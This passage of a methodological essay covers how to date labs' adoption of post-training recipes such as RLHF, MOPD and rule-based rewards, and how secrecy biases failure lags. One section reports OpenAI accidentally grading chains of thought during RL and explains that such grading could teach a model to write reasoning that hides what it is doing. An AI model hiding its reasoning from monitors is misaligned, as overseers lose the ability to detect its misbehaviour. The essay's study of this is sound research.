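If adoption means use by half of the models, the recipe was adopted sometime between quarter 2 and quarter 4. Excluding the reports with no information on the recipe gives quarter 3, but hides that adoption could have been a quarter earlier or later.

The six models from 2026 in Lambert and Timbers's survey can be treated in the same way. Three used MOPD, Microsoft reports another method for its model, and no method is reported for Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 used a form of distillation that may or may not count as MOPD. If it doesn't count, the share of models using MOPD is between 50 and 67 per cent, depending on what Kimi K2.5 used. If it does, the share is between 67 and 83 per cent. With only six models, the decision about GLM-5 and the missing information about Kimi K2.5 can each change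 the share by about 17 percentage points.

If a developer describes every stage of post-training in detail and never mentions a prominent new method, it probably didn't use that method. An omission is weaker evidence when the report covers post-training in one paragraph, because the developer may have used almost anything. If researchers recorded how fully each report describes the relevant stage, they could treat omissions from detailed reports as probable non-use and see how much the bounds change.

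### Which models make the list

The choice of models determines which population the adoption date describes. Cottier and colleagues chose models by the size of the training run, a rule others can repeat, but then had to drop those without enough documentation. Barnett chose models that were the best open ones at release and whose developers had published extensive details. This leaves fewer reports that omit the relevant information, but the result describes developers who publish a lot. The survey by Lambert and Timbers is a teaching aid, and they seem to have picked models that illustrate changes in recipes, so it is a good history but a poor sample for estimating the share of models that use a recipe.

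Papers about a method are an even worse source for the list, because they mostly name its users. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls MOPD a common approach and cites seven works, but doesn't count the developers who used other methods. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 to the known cases of merging specialists. These names can help find an early user that a coder missed, but adding them to the list because such papers mention them would automatically raise the share that uses the method.

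Model size also affects which reports to count. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes MOPD for a document-reading model with 0.8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. The smaller model belongs on a list of all documented models but not on a list of frontier models. Lambert and Timbers's sequence lists DeepSeek five times between December 2024 and April 2026, so a count of developers should include only its first reported use.

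### Coders and vague words

Because many of these decisions are judgements, two people should code every report separately. The percentage of reports on which they agree makes them look better than they are, since even two people who guessed would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Suppose the first coder records 8 uses, 3 other methods and 9 silent reports, as above, the second records 10, 2 and 8, and they agree on 15 of the 20 reports. Then pₒ is 0.75 and pₑ is (8 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 9 × 8)/400, or about 0.40, so kappa is 0.59, a middling result. The disagreement may affect the adoption date more than kappa suggests. The second coder's lower bound is 50 per cent, so at least half of the models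 use the recipe by that count, but the first coder's results leave this uncertain. Publishing the sentences behind each answer lets other people judge the disputed cases.

Some of these disputes come from vague terms, and "RLHF" is a frequent example. *Reviewing Post-Training Techniques from Recent Open LLMs* describes a phase called RLHF in the training of Alibaba's Qwen-2. In that phase, Alibaba trained a reward model, used it to rank the language model's answers, and then trained the language model on the resulting pairs with DPO. A coder who took "RLHF" to mean PPO would record the wrong algorithm. *The state of post-training in 2025*, a newsletter post from Interconnects, uses "preference finetuning" as a broader term than RLHF, and a report that used only that phrase could refer to either PPO or DPO. "Distillation" is also ambiguous because it covers both MOPD and ordinary fine-tuning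 on another model's answers.

The safest rule is to code no more specifically than the text allows. A report that mentions RLHF without naming an algorithm then counts as evidence of preference training, but not as evidence for or against PPO or DPO. This widens the bounds for each algorithm to reflect uncertainty that already existed. Even the broad category can be hard to apply. In V4, for tasks without a simple automatic check, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with the language model itself, which it trained to grade answers against written criteria using only a small set of human annotations. Whether V4 used RLHF depends on whether the definition requires a separate reward model and how much of the judging it requires people to do.

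## What closed frontier labs disclose about their training

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and publish much less about training than open-weight developers do. Outsiders have to work from blog posts, research papers, documentation for customers and system cards, which are documents on a model's risks and safety tests that a lab releases with the model. A statement in any of these can establish up to four things:

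1. The method exists. The lab describes it well enough for an outsider to recognise it.
2. The lab tried it. It trained at least one model this way, perhaps only for an experiment.
3. The lab trained a named product with it.
4. Since when. The lab gives a date or an event from which it used the method.

The first claim alone doesn't limit when the lab first used the method, because a lab can publish an idea before training anything with it. The second implies that the lab first used the method no later than the date of its statement. The third implies that it did so no later than the release date of the product it names, which is the same limit as for open-weight models. Only the fourth can rule out an earlier start.

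### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a way of teaching a chatbot which requests to refuse and how to word the refusal. OpenAI's researchers first break the policy into yes-or-no propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgmental". A second language model, the grader, estimates how likely each proposition is to be true of a given answer. The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

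R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(p, c)

Here R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, the φᵢ are the grader's probabilities and some combinations of them, and the wᵢ are weights fitted to synthetic examples with a known ranking. Suppose the grader gives a probability of 0.9 that the response contains an apology and 0.2 that it contains judgmental language, and the weights are 1 and −2. The rules then add 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 to the reward. PPO trains the chatbot on the total.

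The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety data and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. These experiments establish the first two claims, but they don't show how OpenAI trained its products. Mu and colleagues used a simplified policy that covered four kinds of unsafe content, and they note that a production policy would have to cover many more.

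In its July 2024 blog post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI states that it had used rule-based rewards "since our GPT‑4 launch, including GPT‑4o mini". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this statement puts the first use no later than that month, 16 months before the post. OpenAI also writes that it plans to use the method in future models, but that isn't evidence that any later model used it.

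The phrase "since our GPT-4 launch" doesn't specify exactly when OpenAI began using rule-based rewards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI then spent months testing the model and improving its safeguards. If the launched version had already been trained with rule-based rewards, that training probably took place between August 2022 and March 2023.

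The system card also disclosed the method before the 2024 paper. It describes "rule-based reward models", in which a GPT-4 classifier reads an answer, grades it against a written rubric and supplies an extra reward during PPO. If OpenAI first used the method on GPT-4, the disclosure delay was about seven months at most. Counting from the 2024 paper instead would make it 16 months or more.

Whether the two documents describe the same recipe depends on how the recipe is defined. In the 2023 version, the classifier sorts an answer into one of several categories, while the 2024 version combines about 20 features with fitted weights. If the recipe is any reward that a language model assigns by written rules, it was public in March 2023. If the fitted weights are essential, the first public description dates from 2024, and OpenAI's "since" may cover an earlier form of the method. The 2024 date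 would apply to a fault caused by the weights.

OpenAI tied the next method in this line, "safe-completions", to a product from the start. In a post on GPT-5's safety training, OpenAI describes rule-based rewards as developed for GPT-4 and safe-completions as a further step for GPT-5. The method drops the all-or-nothing choice between complying and refusing, and encourages the model to be more careful about unsafe details even when it does help. OpenAI compares GPT-5 with its earlier model o3, which it treats as trained to refuse. The first released model with safe-completions therefore probably came after o3 (April 2025) and no later than GPT-5 (August 2025). Labs rarely state which of their models did not use a method, although this is as useful for dating adoption as knowing which did.

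### How text-davinci-002 came to count as an RLHF model

OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train text-davinci-002, a model it sold access to through its API. For most of 2022, people outside the company believed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) calls RLHF the "core technique" behind its InstructGPT models and describes the standard pipeline with PPO. In the same post, OpenAI announces that "these InstructGPT models" are now the default on its API after more than a year in beta. It adds in a footnote that the deployed versions used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different" training method, which it would describe in a forthcoming publication.

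On the four-part scale, the main text establishes that RLHF existed and that OpenAI had tried it, and strongly implies that OpenAI used it to train the product. However, the footnote states that OpenAI trained the product with a different method, and does not describe it.

Most readers seem to have relied on the main text. In February 2022, InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* presented the new default as GPT-3 fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI's research paper followed in March, describing RLHF in detail and naming the resulting models InstructGPT. When OpenAI released text-davinci-002 the same month, people assumed it was the latest InstructGPT model.

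On 8 November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post by a researcher who writes as janus. Its title originally ended in "due to RLHF". The post describes how text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few answers where the untuned model davinci gave many. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time, often with a probability above 99 per cent on the next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

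janus tested two simpler explanations. If the model had merely become less random, a higher temperature, the setting that makes sampling more random, should have restored the variety. At 1.4 it changed little, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. janus also rewrote parts of an answer and let the model continue, and it often found its way back to the same final sentence. The post attributed all this to RLHF.

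Later that month, people janus considered credible said that OpenAI hadn't trained the model with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus apologised for helping to spread the error and reported finding OpenAI's footnote only that day. janus could no longer remember how the assumption had become unquestioned, but had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and none of them had objected. The acknowledgements in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, include people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They may not have known how OpenAI had trained the model, or may not have felt free to tell an outsider, so one can infer little from insiders' silence.

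OpenAI then described the method in a model index for researchers. It listed text-davinci-002 under "FeedME", defined as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It listed text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, under PPO with a reward model. FeedME resembles the rejection sampling in Llama 2's post-training, except that people choose which answers to keep instead of a reward model. Unlike RLHF, it trains the model only to imitate a fixed set of good answers.

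The distinction between the two methods is less clear than the index suggests. Jan Leike, one of the two OpenAI researchers credited with the January post, said that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few if any from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models. If some were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 learned to imitate their outputs without being trained with RLHF itself. Some people also use "RLHF" for any training on human feedback, which would include FeedME and leave the original date unchanged. The definition used here excludes FeedME because it requires training against a learned reward.

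### The effect on the date and the lag

Suppose a researcher wants to know how long OpenAI's products used RLHF before someone reported mode collapse, and uses the date of the 8 November 2022 post as the failure date.

| Adoption date | Basis | Failure lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI deploys an early InstructGPT in beta | About 22 months |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT becomes the default on the API | 9.4 months |
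| 28 November 2022 | OpenAI releases text-davinci-003, listed under PPO | −0.7 months |

The first two dates are wrong for RLHF, though both are natural readings of OpenAI's announcement. The third gives a negative lag because janus had already documented a fault in a model that OpenAI trained without RLHF. The 9.4 months may be a fair estimate for FeedME, since OpenAI's index listed text-davinci-001, the earlier InstructGPT model on the API, under that method.

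A negative lag can be accurate. In a 2020 RLHF experiment that janus cites, OpenAI trained a summariser too hard against its reward model and saw something like mode collapse, with the summaries all following one peculiar template. The fault was therefore known from a trial before OpenAI released text-davinci-003. Researchers who measure from the first product should expect some negative lags, and should check which recipe each failure report is about before discarding a negative lag.

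Correcting the training method also reopened the question of whether RLHF causes mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post also from Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003 and did not find the preference for 97 again. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than those of the two tuned models. One suggested reason is that RLHF penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which ordinary fine-tuning usually does not do.

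A commenter on that post wasn't persuaded, because they had found text-davinci-003's poetry much less varied than text-davinci-002's. Measuring the spread of next-token probabilities could miss this, because a model's wording might vary even if all its stories end the same way. The test's author agreed that the effect was hard to measure, but added that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report did show that the model was less varied after RLHF. The evidence leaves the cause open, but by then the link between RLHF and mode collapse was widely accepted, and several later posts assumed it.

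### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

The argument resumed on LessWrong in February 2025, when one poster called the episode a definitive case of lying about research. The accusation rests on how readers understood OpenAI's wording. The company described RLHF at length, used the same name for the models in the paper and the ones it sold, and put the difference in a footnote. The poster challenged others to name anyone who had read the announcement correctly before the model index appeared.

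A defender of OpenAI replied that the company had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the paper, and that a very careful reader of the documentation could have avoided confusing the two. The defender conceded that the mistake was easy to make and that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to correct it, though individual researchers had.

OpenAI's phrase "slightly different" was misleading, because the method uses no reinforcement learning and readers could not have worked that out from the post. The footnote is evidence against deliberate deception, since OpenAI could have hidden the difference by not mentioning it.

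Both sides also relied on a doubtful date for OpenAI's model index. The accuser counted ten months of confusion, from January 2022 until the index was published in October. But a comment under janus's November correction describes the index as newly released and covering text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November, so at least that version of the index was later than October. OpenAI has since taken the page down, and only an archived copy survives.

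### Chains of thought graded by accident

Labs also say what they don't do in training. OpenAI has a policy against grading its models' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) during reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on this reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but hides what it is doing, which would make the chain of thought useless for detecting misbehaviour.

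In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this policy by mistake. Its post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, calls direct grading one of the clearest risks to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that during some training of recent models, the language models that assigned scores had read transcripts that included the reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation that discussed the matter with OpenAI staff, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A secondhand news summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, dates the disclosure to 7 May 2026 and lists the affected models, from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also reports that OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor.

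A coder relying on the policy would have recorded all those models as trained without such grading. The policy was evidence of what OpenAI intended, but OpenAI didn't know at first that its training had departed from it. If the list is right, OpenAI had released a model trained with such grading by November 2025, when GPT-5.1 came out, about six months before the disclosure.

Whether this counts as adoption depends on the purpose. OpenAI never adopted the practice by Beal and Rogers's standard of continued use, but a lag used to measure public exposure should still start with the first affected model. Unintended use needs its own code so that researchers can include or exclude it as their purpose requires.

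### Grading the statements

| Statement | Method described? | Tried? | Named product? | Since when? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based rewards, paper and post of 2024 | In detail | Yes | GPT-4, GPT-4o mini | "Since our GPT‑4 launch" |
| Safe-completions, post on GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | GPT-5 | After o3, by inference |
| RLHF, main text of January 2022 | Yes | Yes | Implied, then qualified in a footnote | No reliable date |
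| Method of the deployed models, footnote of January 2022 | No | Yes | InstructGPT models on the API | No |
| FeedME, model index | Briefly | Yes | text-davinci-002 and others | No |
| PPO, model index | Briefly | Yes | text-davinci-003 | No |
| Graded chains of thought, 2026 | Yes | Yes, by accident | Several GPT-5 models | No |

OpenAI made all of these statements, so they don't show how often other labs disclose a method. Even the most detailed one ties the start of a method's use to a product launch and doesn't give the date of a training run. For most of the others, the product's release date is the best available limit on when that use began.

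Labs publish a system card for a particular model at about the time they release it, so the card doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what happened a year earlier. However, system cards are about safety, which affects which methods they cover. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explains how rule-based reward models shaped refusals, while the technical report on the same model mentions RLHF but gives no further details of the training method. A card is therefore more likely to help date a technique for refusals than a change in the algorithm used to teach a model mathematics. If a card doesn't mention GRPO, for instance, that is hardly evidence that the lab didn't use it.

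The text-davinci-002 case suggests that researchers should grade the four claims separately and keep any footnotes with the sentences they quote as evidence. A shared name such as "InstructGPT" isn't enough to connect a paper to a product, so the third claim should require the exact model identifier. If the lab mentions a "similar" method, researchers should record the product's method as unknown until the lab describes it.

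Researchers should also save a dated copy of each page. Corrections don't reach every copy of an error, and janus left most of the original post unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" for "RLHF". A program that searches old posts for reports of RLHF's faults will still find reports about text-davinci-002.

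## How unreported practice biases the adoption date

If a lab discloses a recipe long after starting to use it, or never discloses it, the adoption date based on public evidence is too late. How this affects the failure lag also depends on when the failure became public, because labs can keep faults private as well as methods.

### The effect of secrecy on the lag

Let d be the disclosure delay in months, and let e be the number of months between the discovery of the failure and the first public report of it. The public adoption date is then d months late and the public failure date is e months late, so

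observed lag = true lag + e − d

The lag between adopting a recipe and discovering a serious fault in it looks shorter when labs adopt the recipe secretly and longer when they keep the fault secret. If a lab starts using a recipe in January 2024 and discovers a serious fault in January 2025, the true lag is 12 months, but the observed lag depends on when the lab discloses the recipe and the fault.

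| Recipe becomes public | Fault becomes public | d | e | Observed lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | March 2025 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| September 2024 | September 2025 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| March 2024 | September 2025 | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| March 2025 | March 2025 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the lag is right only because the two delays cancel. In the last row, the lab reveals a practice and its fault in the same post, as OpenAI did with the accidentally graded chains of thought. A researcher who takes both dates from the post gets a lag of zero, however long the lab used the practice before noticing the fault.

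The value of e depends partly on whose discovery counts. If the lag measures how long the public went without a warning, the first public report is the failure date and e is zero by definition. If any discovery counts, e is still small when outsiders find the fault first and report it promptly. In both cases only d remains, so the observed lag is too short.

Averaging over many recipes doesn't remove the error, because the average lag is wrong by the average of e − d. Comparisons between recipes are safer only if e − d is similar for each. Suppose the true lag is 12 months for both an old and a new recipe, and e is zero. If labs took 4 months to disclose the old recipe and 10 to disclose the new one, the observed lags would be 8 and 2 months. Developers would seem to have become four times as fast at finding faults, although the only change was that labs took longer to disclose the recipe.

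### Four biases

| Bias | Adoption date | Failure lag |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | Too late | Too short |
| Permanent silence | Too late, or no date at all | Too short, or missing |
| Selective disclosure | Too late, most of all for valuable recipes | Too short if labs hide methods, too long if they hide faults |
| Misattribution | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |

Delayed disclosure also biases the adoption date later when the criterion involves several labs. If a recipe counts as adopted once three labs use it, the date when three labs are publicly known to have used it can't be earlier than the date when three labs had actually used it, because no lab's use becomes public before it happens.

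If a lab never discloses that it uses a recipe, its use is never counted. Suppose five of eight frontier labs use a recipe and only two ever disclose it. If adoption means use by at least half the labs, the recipe has been adopted, but the public record will never show it. If adoption means first use, the recorded date is when the earliest user that discloses began using the recipe. A recipe that no lab discloses is missing from any study of failure lags, along with its faults.

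Labs choose which methods to disclose, so published methods are not a random sample of those in use. A lab has more reason to reveal a method that makes it look responsible, or one that rivals already have. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how unpublished methods spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct them from public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs followed within months. Once competitors have copied a method, the inventor loses little by publishing it. Delays are therefore probably longest for the recipes that give the greatest advantage and shorter for safety techniques, so comparing the lags of the two kinds is risky.

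Misattribution is the only one of the four that can make the adoption date too early. For example, people who believed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model dated the use of RLHF in OpenAI's products about eight months too early. The opposite mistake, crediting a recipe's early use to another method, makes the date too late.

### Why more data from open developers doesn't help

A larger sample reduces random error, but not the difference between the developers in the sample and those outside it. Suppose closed labs adopt a recipe in month 4 on average and open developers in month 10, with a standard deviation of 3 months among the open ones. A sample of ten open developers would give an estimate of about month 10, with a margin of error of roughly 1.9 months. A sample of a thousand would give about the same estimate, with a margin of 0.2 months. The second estimate looks far more reliable, but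 both are about six months too late for the closed labs.

Even the direction of the gap between open and closed developers varies, so a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of months. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with the first reasoning models and DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, with GRPO. It also notes that big labs still follow the academic literature, so closed labs may adopt an open developer's method after it is published. Open developers' dates introduce bias only when a researcher uses them for a population that includes closed labs.

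### Delays for GPT-3 and Gopher

The best evidence on the length of delays comes from Ben Cottier's case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar language models. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises them. Cottier was studying how such models spread from one developer to others, and for some of them he could compare the date training ended with the date of the paper.

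| Model | Developer | End of training | Paper | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 (best guess) | May 2020 | 7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | About January 2022 | May 2022 | 4 |

Part of each gap is the time it takes to test a model and write about it. Cottier guessed that this took about three months for GPT-3, so OpenAI could have published four months sooner. By similar reasoning, DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thought both companies had waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. An OpenAI employee confirmed to another researcher that the company had held the GPT-3 paper back.

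The whole gap matters for dating adoption, including the unavoidable part. Even Meta, which was trying to replicate GPT-3 and share the result, took four months to publish. The gaps in the table also understate disclosure delays, because a developer is already using a recipe when training begins. DeepMind started training Gopher in November 2020, 13 months before the paper.

The table covers only three models, and the date for GPT-3 is a guess. Its delays are for whole models trained before ChatGPT made the business so competitive, and a lab may hide a single technique for longer than a model it wants to sell. Most importantly, the table can include only delays that have ended. It omits any method that a lab has kept secret since 2020, so the average known delay is probably shorter than the average of all delays.

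Cottier was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, then the three leading developers of language models, would become less open, on average, about publishing their results. Later evidence mostly supports his prediction.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, these changes included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The changes particularly affected work that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

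The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the same story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind didn't allow some papers to appear at all, which would mean permanent silence rather than a delay. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions that the company held back both work in which Google's own models performed worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these accounts rely on one newspaper's interviews, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

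If the reports are right, the rules increase both d and e. An embargo on a paper about a new technique adds six months to d, on top of the months spent writing. Holding back a paper about a product's weaknesses increases e until somebody outside DeepMind finds the same weaknesses. Outsiders don't know which effect is larger, so they can't tell whether lags for DeepMind's recipes look too short or too long.

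Staff turnover makes it more likely that several labs use a method before any of them publishes it. Nolan cites an analysis by the data company Zeki of people who left research and advanced engineering jobs at DeepMind in the year to August 2026. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The public record would not show whether they took any particular recipe with them.

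Reports on individual models have also become less dependable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with the model card and report for Gemini 2.5. A coder who dates a method by the model's release would have recorded Gemini 2.5's methods as unreported until the report appeared, and could then have assigned them the right month.

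### Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) applied 100 yes-or-no indicators to the flagship models of 13 companies. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two team members scored each indicator independently, agreed on 89.4 per cent of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.

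Three indicators concern training methods:

- whether the developer discloses every stage of the model's development
- whether it clearly describes the learning objective of each stage, or the kind of change the stage makes to the model
- whether it releases code with which others can train and run the model

The indicators on methods belong to a group of 34 "upstream" indicators, which also cover data, computing power and cost. The average upstream score was 9.2 and the median was 6. IBM satisfied all 34, including those on methods, while Mistral and Midjourney satisfied none. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3, and those points may not have been for methods, since nine of the 13 companies earned a point by naming their computing provider.

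Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, also reports that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators for basic model information. One of these indicators covers whether the model derives from another, such as a teacher used for distillation. Researchers therefore can't rely on standard disclosures to find out whether these companies use a method like MOPD.

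The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues changed the test. They made several indicators stricter and left only 9 of the 100 unchanged. The drop in participation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 74 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, and in 2025 only 30 per cent did.

The Index is a better measure of whether a company discloses its training methods than of how long it waits to disclose them. A company can get full marks for methods by describing how it trained its current flagship model, without disclosing when it first used any of the techniques. If a company scores low, a researcher will probably find no confirmed use of a recipe there, but cannot tell from the score how long the company has used it.

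### Efficiency differences among 809 models

If some developers get more out of the same computing power than others, they may be using better methods that they haven't disclosed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

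ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and c is the computing power used to train it. The term δₜ captures progress shared by all developers in period t, νⱼ captures the advantage of developer j, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model. A developer's advantage has the same effect as multiplying its computing power by 10^(νⱼ/β). For Microsoft νⱼ is 1.407 and β is 0.789, which makes its computing power go about 60 times as far as that of small developers.

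Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 over the period, and developers' advantages a factor of up to 61. Even so, computing power accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

This is only indirect evidence of undisclosed methods. The developer term includes good data, teacher models and skilled engineering, none of which requires a secret algorithm. The term also doesn't measure secrecy, since NVIDIA has the largest advantage in the study yet publishes long reports on its training. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose methods are the hardest to learn about, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The computing power figures for the large closed models are outside estimates that Mertens and colleagues describe as very uncertain, although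 their main results held when they left those models out.

The effect of a secret method could also be included in any of the last three terms. If several labs adopted the method at about the same time, its effect would look like shared progress. If one lab adopted it halfway through the period, much of its effect would be included in the terms for individual models, because the study treats each developer's advantage as fixed over time. The study also excludes reasoning models, for which recipes such as RLVR matter most. A recipe can also have serious faults without changing a model's MMLU-Pro score.

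### Documentation under the EU AI Act

European law now requires companies to record some of the missing information. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation about how it trained and tested the model. Under Annex XI, this must cover the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

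Very little of this is public. Providers must give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, and the authorities must protect trade secrets. Providers have to publish only a summary of the content they trained on, which covers data and not algorithms. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the Act's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly for disclosures about how people use their models. They scored models released before the duties began, so it is too early to judge the law's effect from their results.

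Access to the files would help with misattribution and silence, since officials could see which methods a company used for a given model. It would help less with delay, because Annex XI requires the model's release date but not the date when the developer first used each technique. Even an official with the complete file might only be able to give a latest possible date for first use.

### Dating with intervals

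The simplest correction is to report two dates instead of one. The later date is the first confirmed use, usually the release of a model that the developer says it trained with the recipe. The earlier date is the earliest possible use, which is harder to establish. The best evidence for it is a statement that the developer trained its previous model another way. Someone else's publication of the method is weaker evidence, because the developer may have invented it independently before then. If there is no evidence, the earlier date has to go back to when the developer could first have trained a model this way.

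The discovery date of a recipe's fault may also be known only as a range. If a lab first used a recipe between March and November 2024, and someone first discovered its fault between January and April 2025, the lag is at least 2 months (November to January) and at most 13 (March to April). A single figure, such as 7 months, would hide how wide that range is.

Statisticians call an adoption date interval-censored when they know only that it fell between two times. Bruce Turnbull published a standard way of combining such dates in 1976. His estimator finds the adoption curve that makes the observed intervals most probable, without assuming an S-shape or any other form.

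| Lab | Earliest possible use (month) | First confirmed use (month) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 14 |
| D | 12 | 18 |

The intervals overlap in months 4 to 6, 8 to 10 and 12 to 14, and the estimator assigns all adoption to these three slots, starting with a third in each. Lab A could only have adopted in the first slot and Lab D only in the last, while Lab B is split equally between the first two and Lab C between the last two. Averaging over the four labs gives shares of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent. The estimator then splits B and C again in proportion to these shares, which gives 40, 20 and 40 per cent, and repeats this until the shares stop changing. The middle slot's share falls to zero, so the estimate is that half of the labs adopted in months 4 to 6 and half in months 12 to 14.

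If adoption means use by half of the labs, the estimated date is month 6 at the latest. Counting only from each lab's first confirmed use would give month 10. With four labs, the result is too uncertain to be much use on its own, so the estimator is better suited to dozens of developers.

Turnbull's method also assumes that an interval's length and position give no information about when within it a lab adopted the recipe. Selective disclosure breaks this assumption. If the labs that adopt a recipe earliest also hide it longest, their true adoption dates lie near the start of their intervals, and the estimated adoption curve will be too late.

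A lab that never discloses anything has an interval with no end and doesn't affect the estimate. Adding two such labs to the four in the example would leave the curve unchanged, which amounts to assuming that they behaved like the others. If the curve is correct for the first four but the other two may have behaved differently, the share of all six labs using the recipe by month 6 could be anywhere from 33 to 67 per cent. Model reports that don't mention the recipe produce the same kind of bounds.

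### Testing several delays

A researcher can also recalculate the result under different assumed delays. Suppose the observed lag is 10 months for recipe X and 4 months for recipe Y, and the researcher concludes that developers found Y's fault faster. The table assumes that both faults became public immediately, so the true lag is the observed lag plus the assumed delay, d. The table's delays of 7 and 12 months are the gaps for GPT-3 and Gopher.

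| Assumed d for X | Assumed d for Y | Lag for X | Lag for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 17 | 11 |
| 7 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

The conclusion holds as long as Y's disclosure delay exceeds X's by less than six months. Reporting this break-even figure is more useful than choosing one correction, because readers can compare it with what they know about the labs. Six months is also the length of the embargo reported at DeepMind, so the conclusion would be weak if both recipes came from DeepMind, X before the new rules and Y after them.

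### What stays unknown

None of these methods can date the use of a recipe by a lab that never discloses it. If two labs have identical public records, but one has used the recipe since 2023 and the other has never used it, any calculation based on those records must give the same answer for both, however many other developers it includes. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified. Assumptions can narrow the range of possible dates, but the data can't show whether the assumptions are true.

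Only new evidence about the lab, such as testimony from former staff, court documents or a regulator's findings, would settle the question. Until then, a researcher can either limit the stated population to developers that disclose their methods or include labs that don't and report the full range of dates. If a lab hides both a recipe and its fault, researchers have no lag to correct, because nobody outside the lab knows that either exists.

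## DPO and GRPO dated by every proxy

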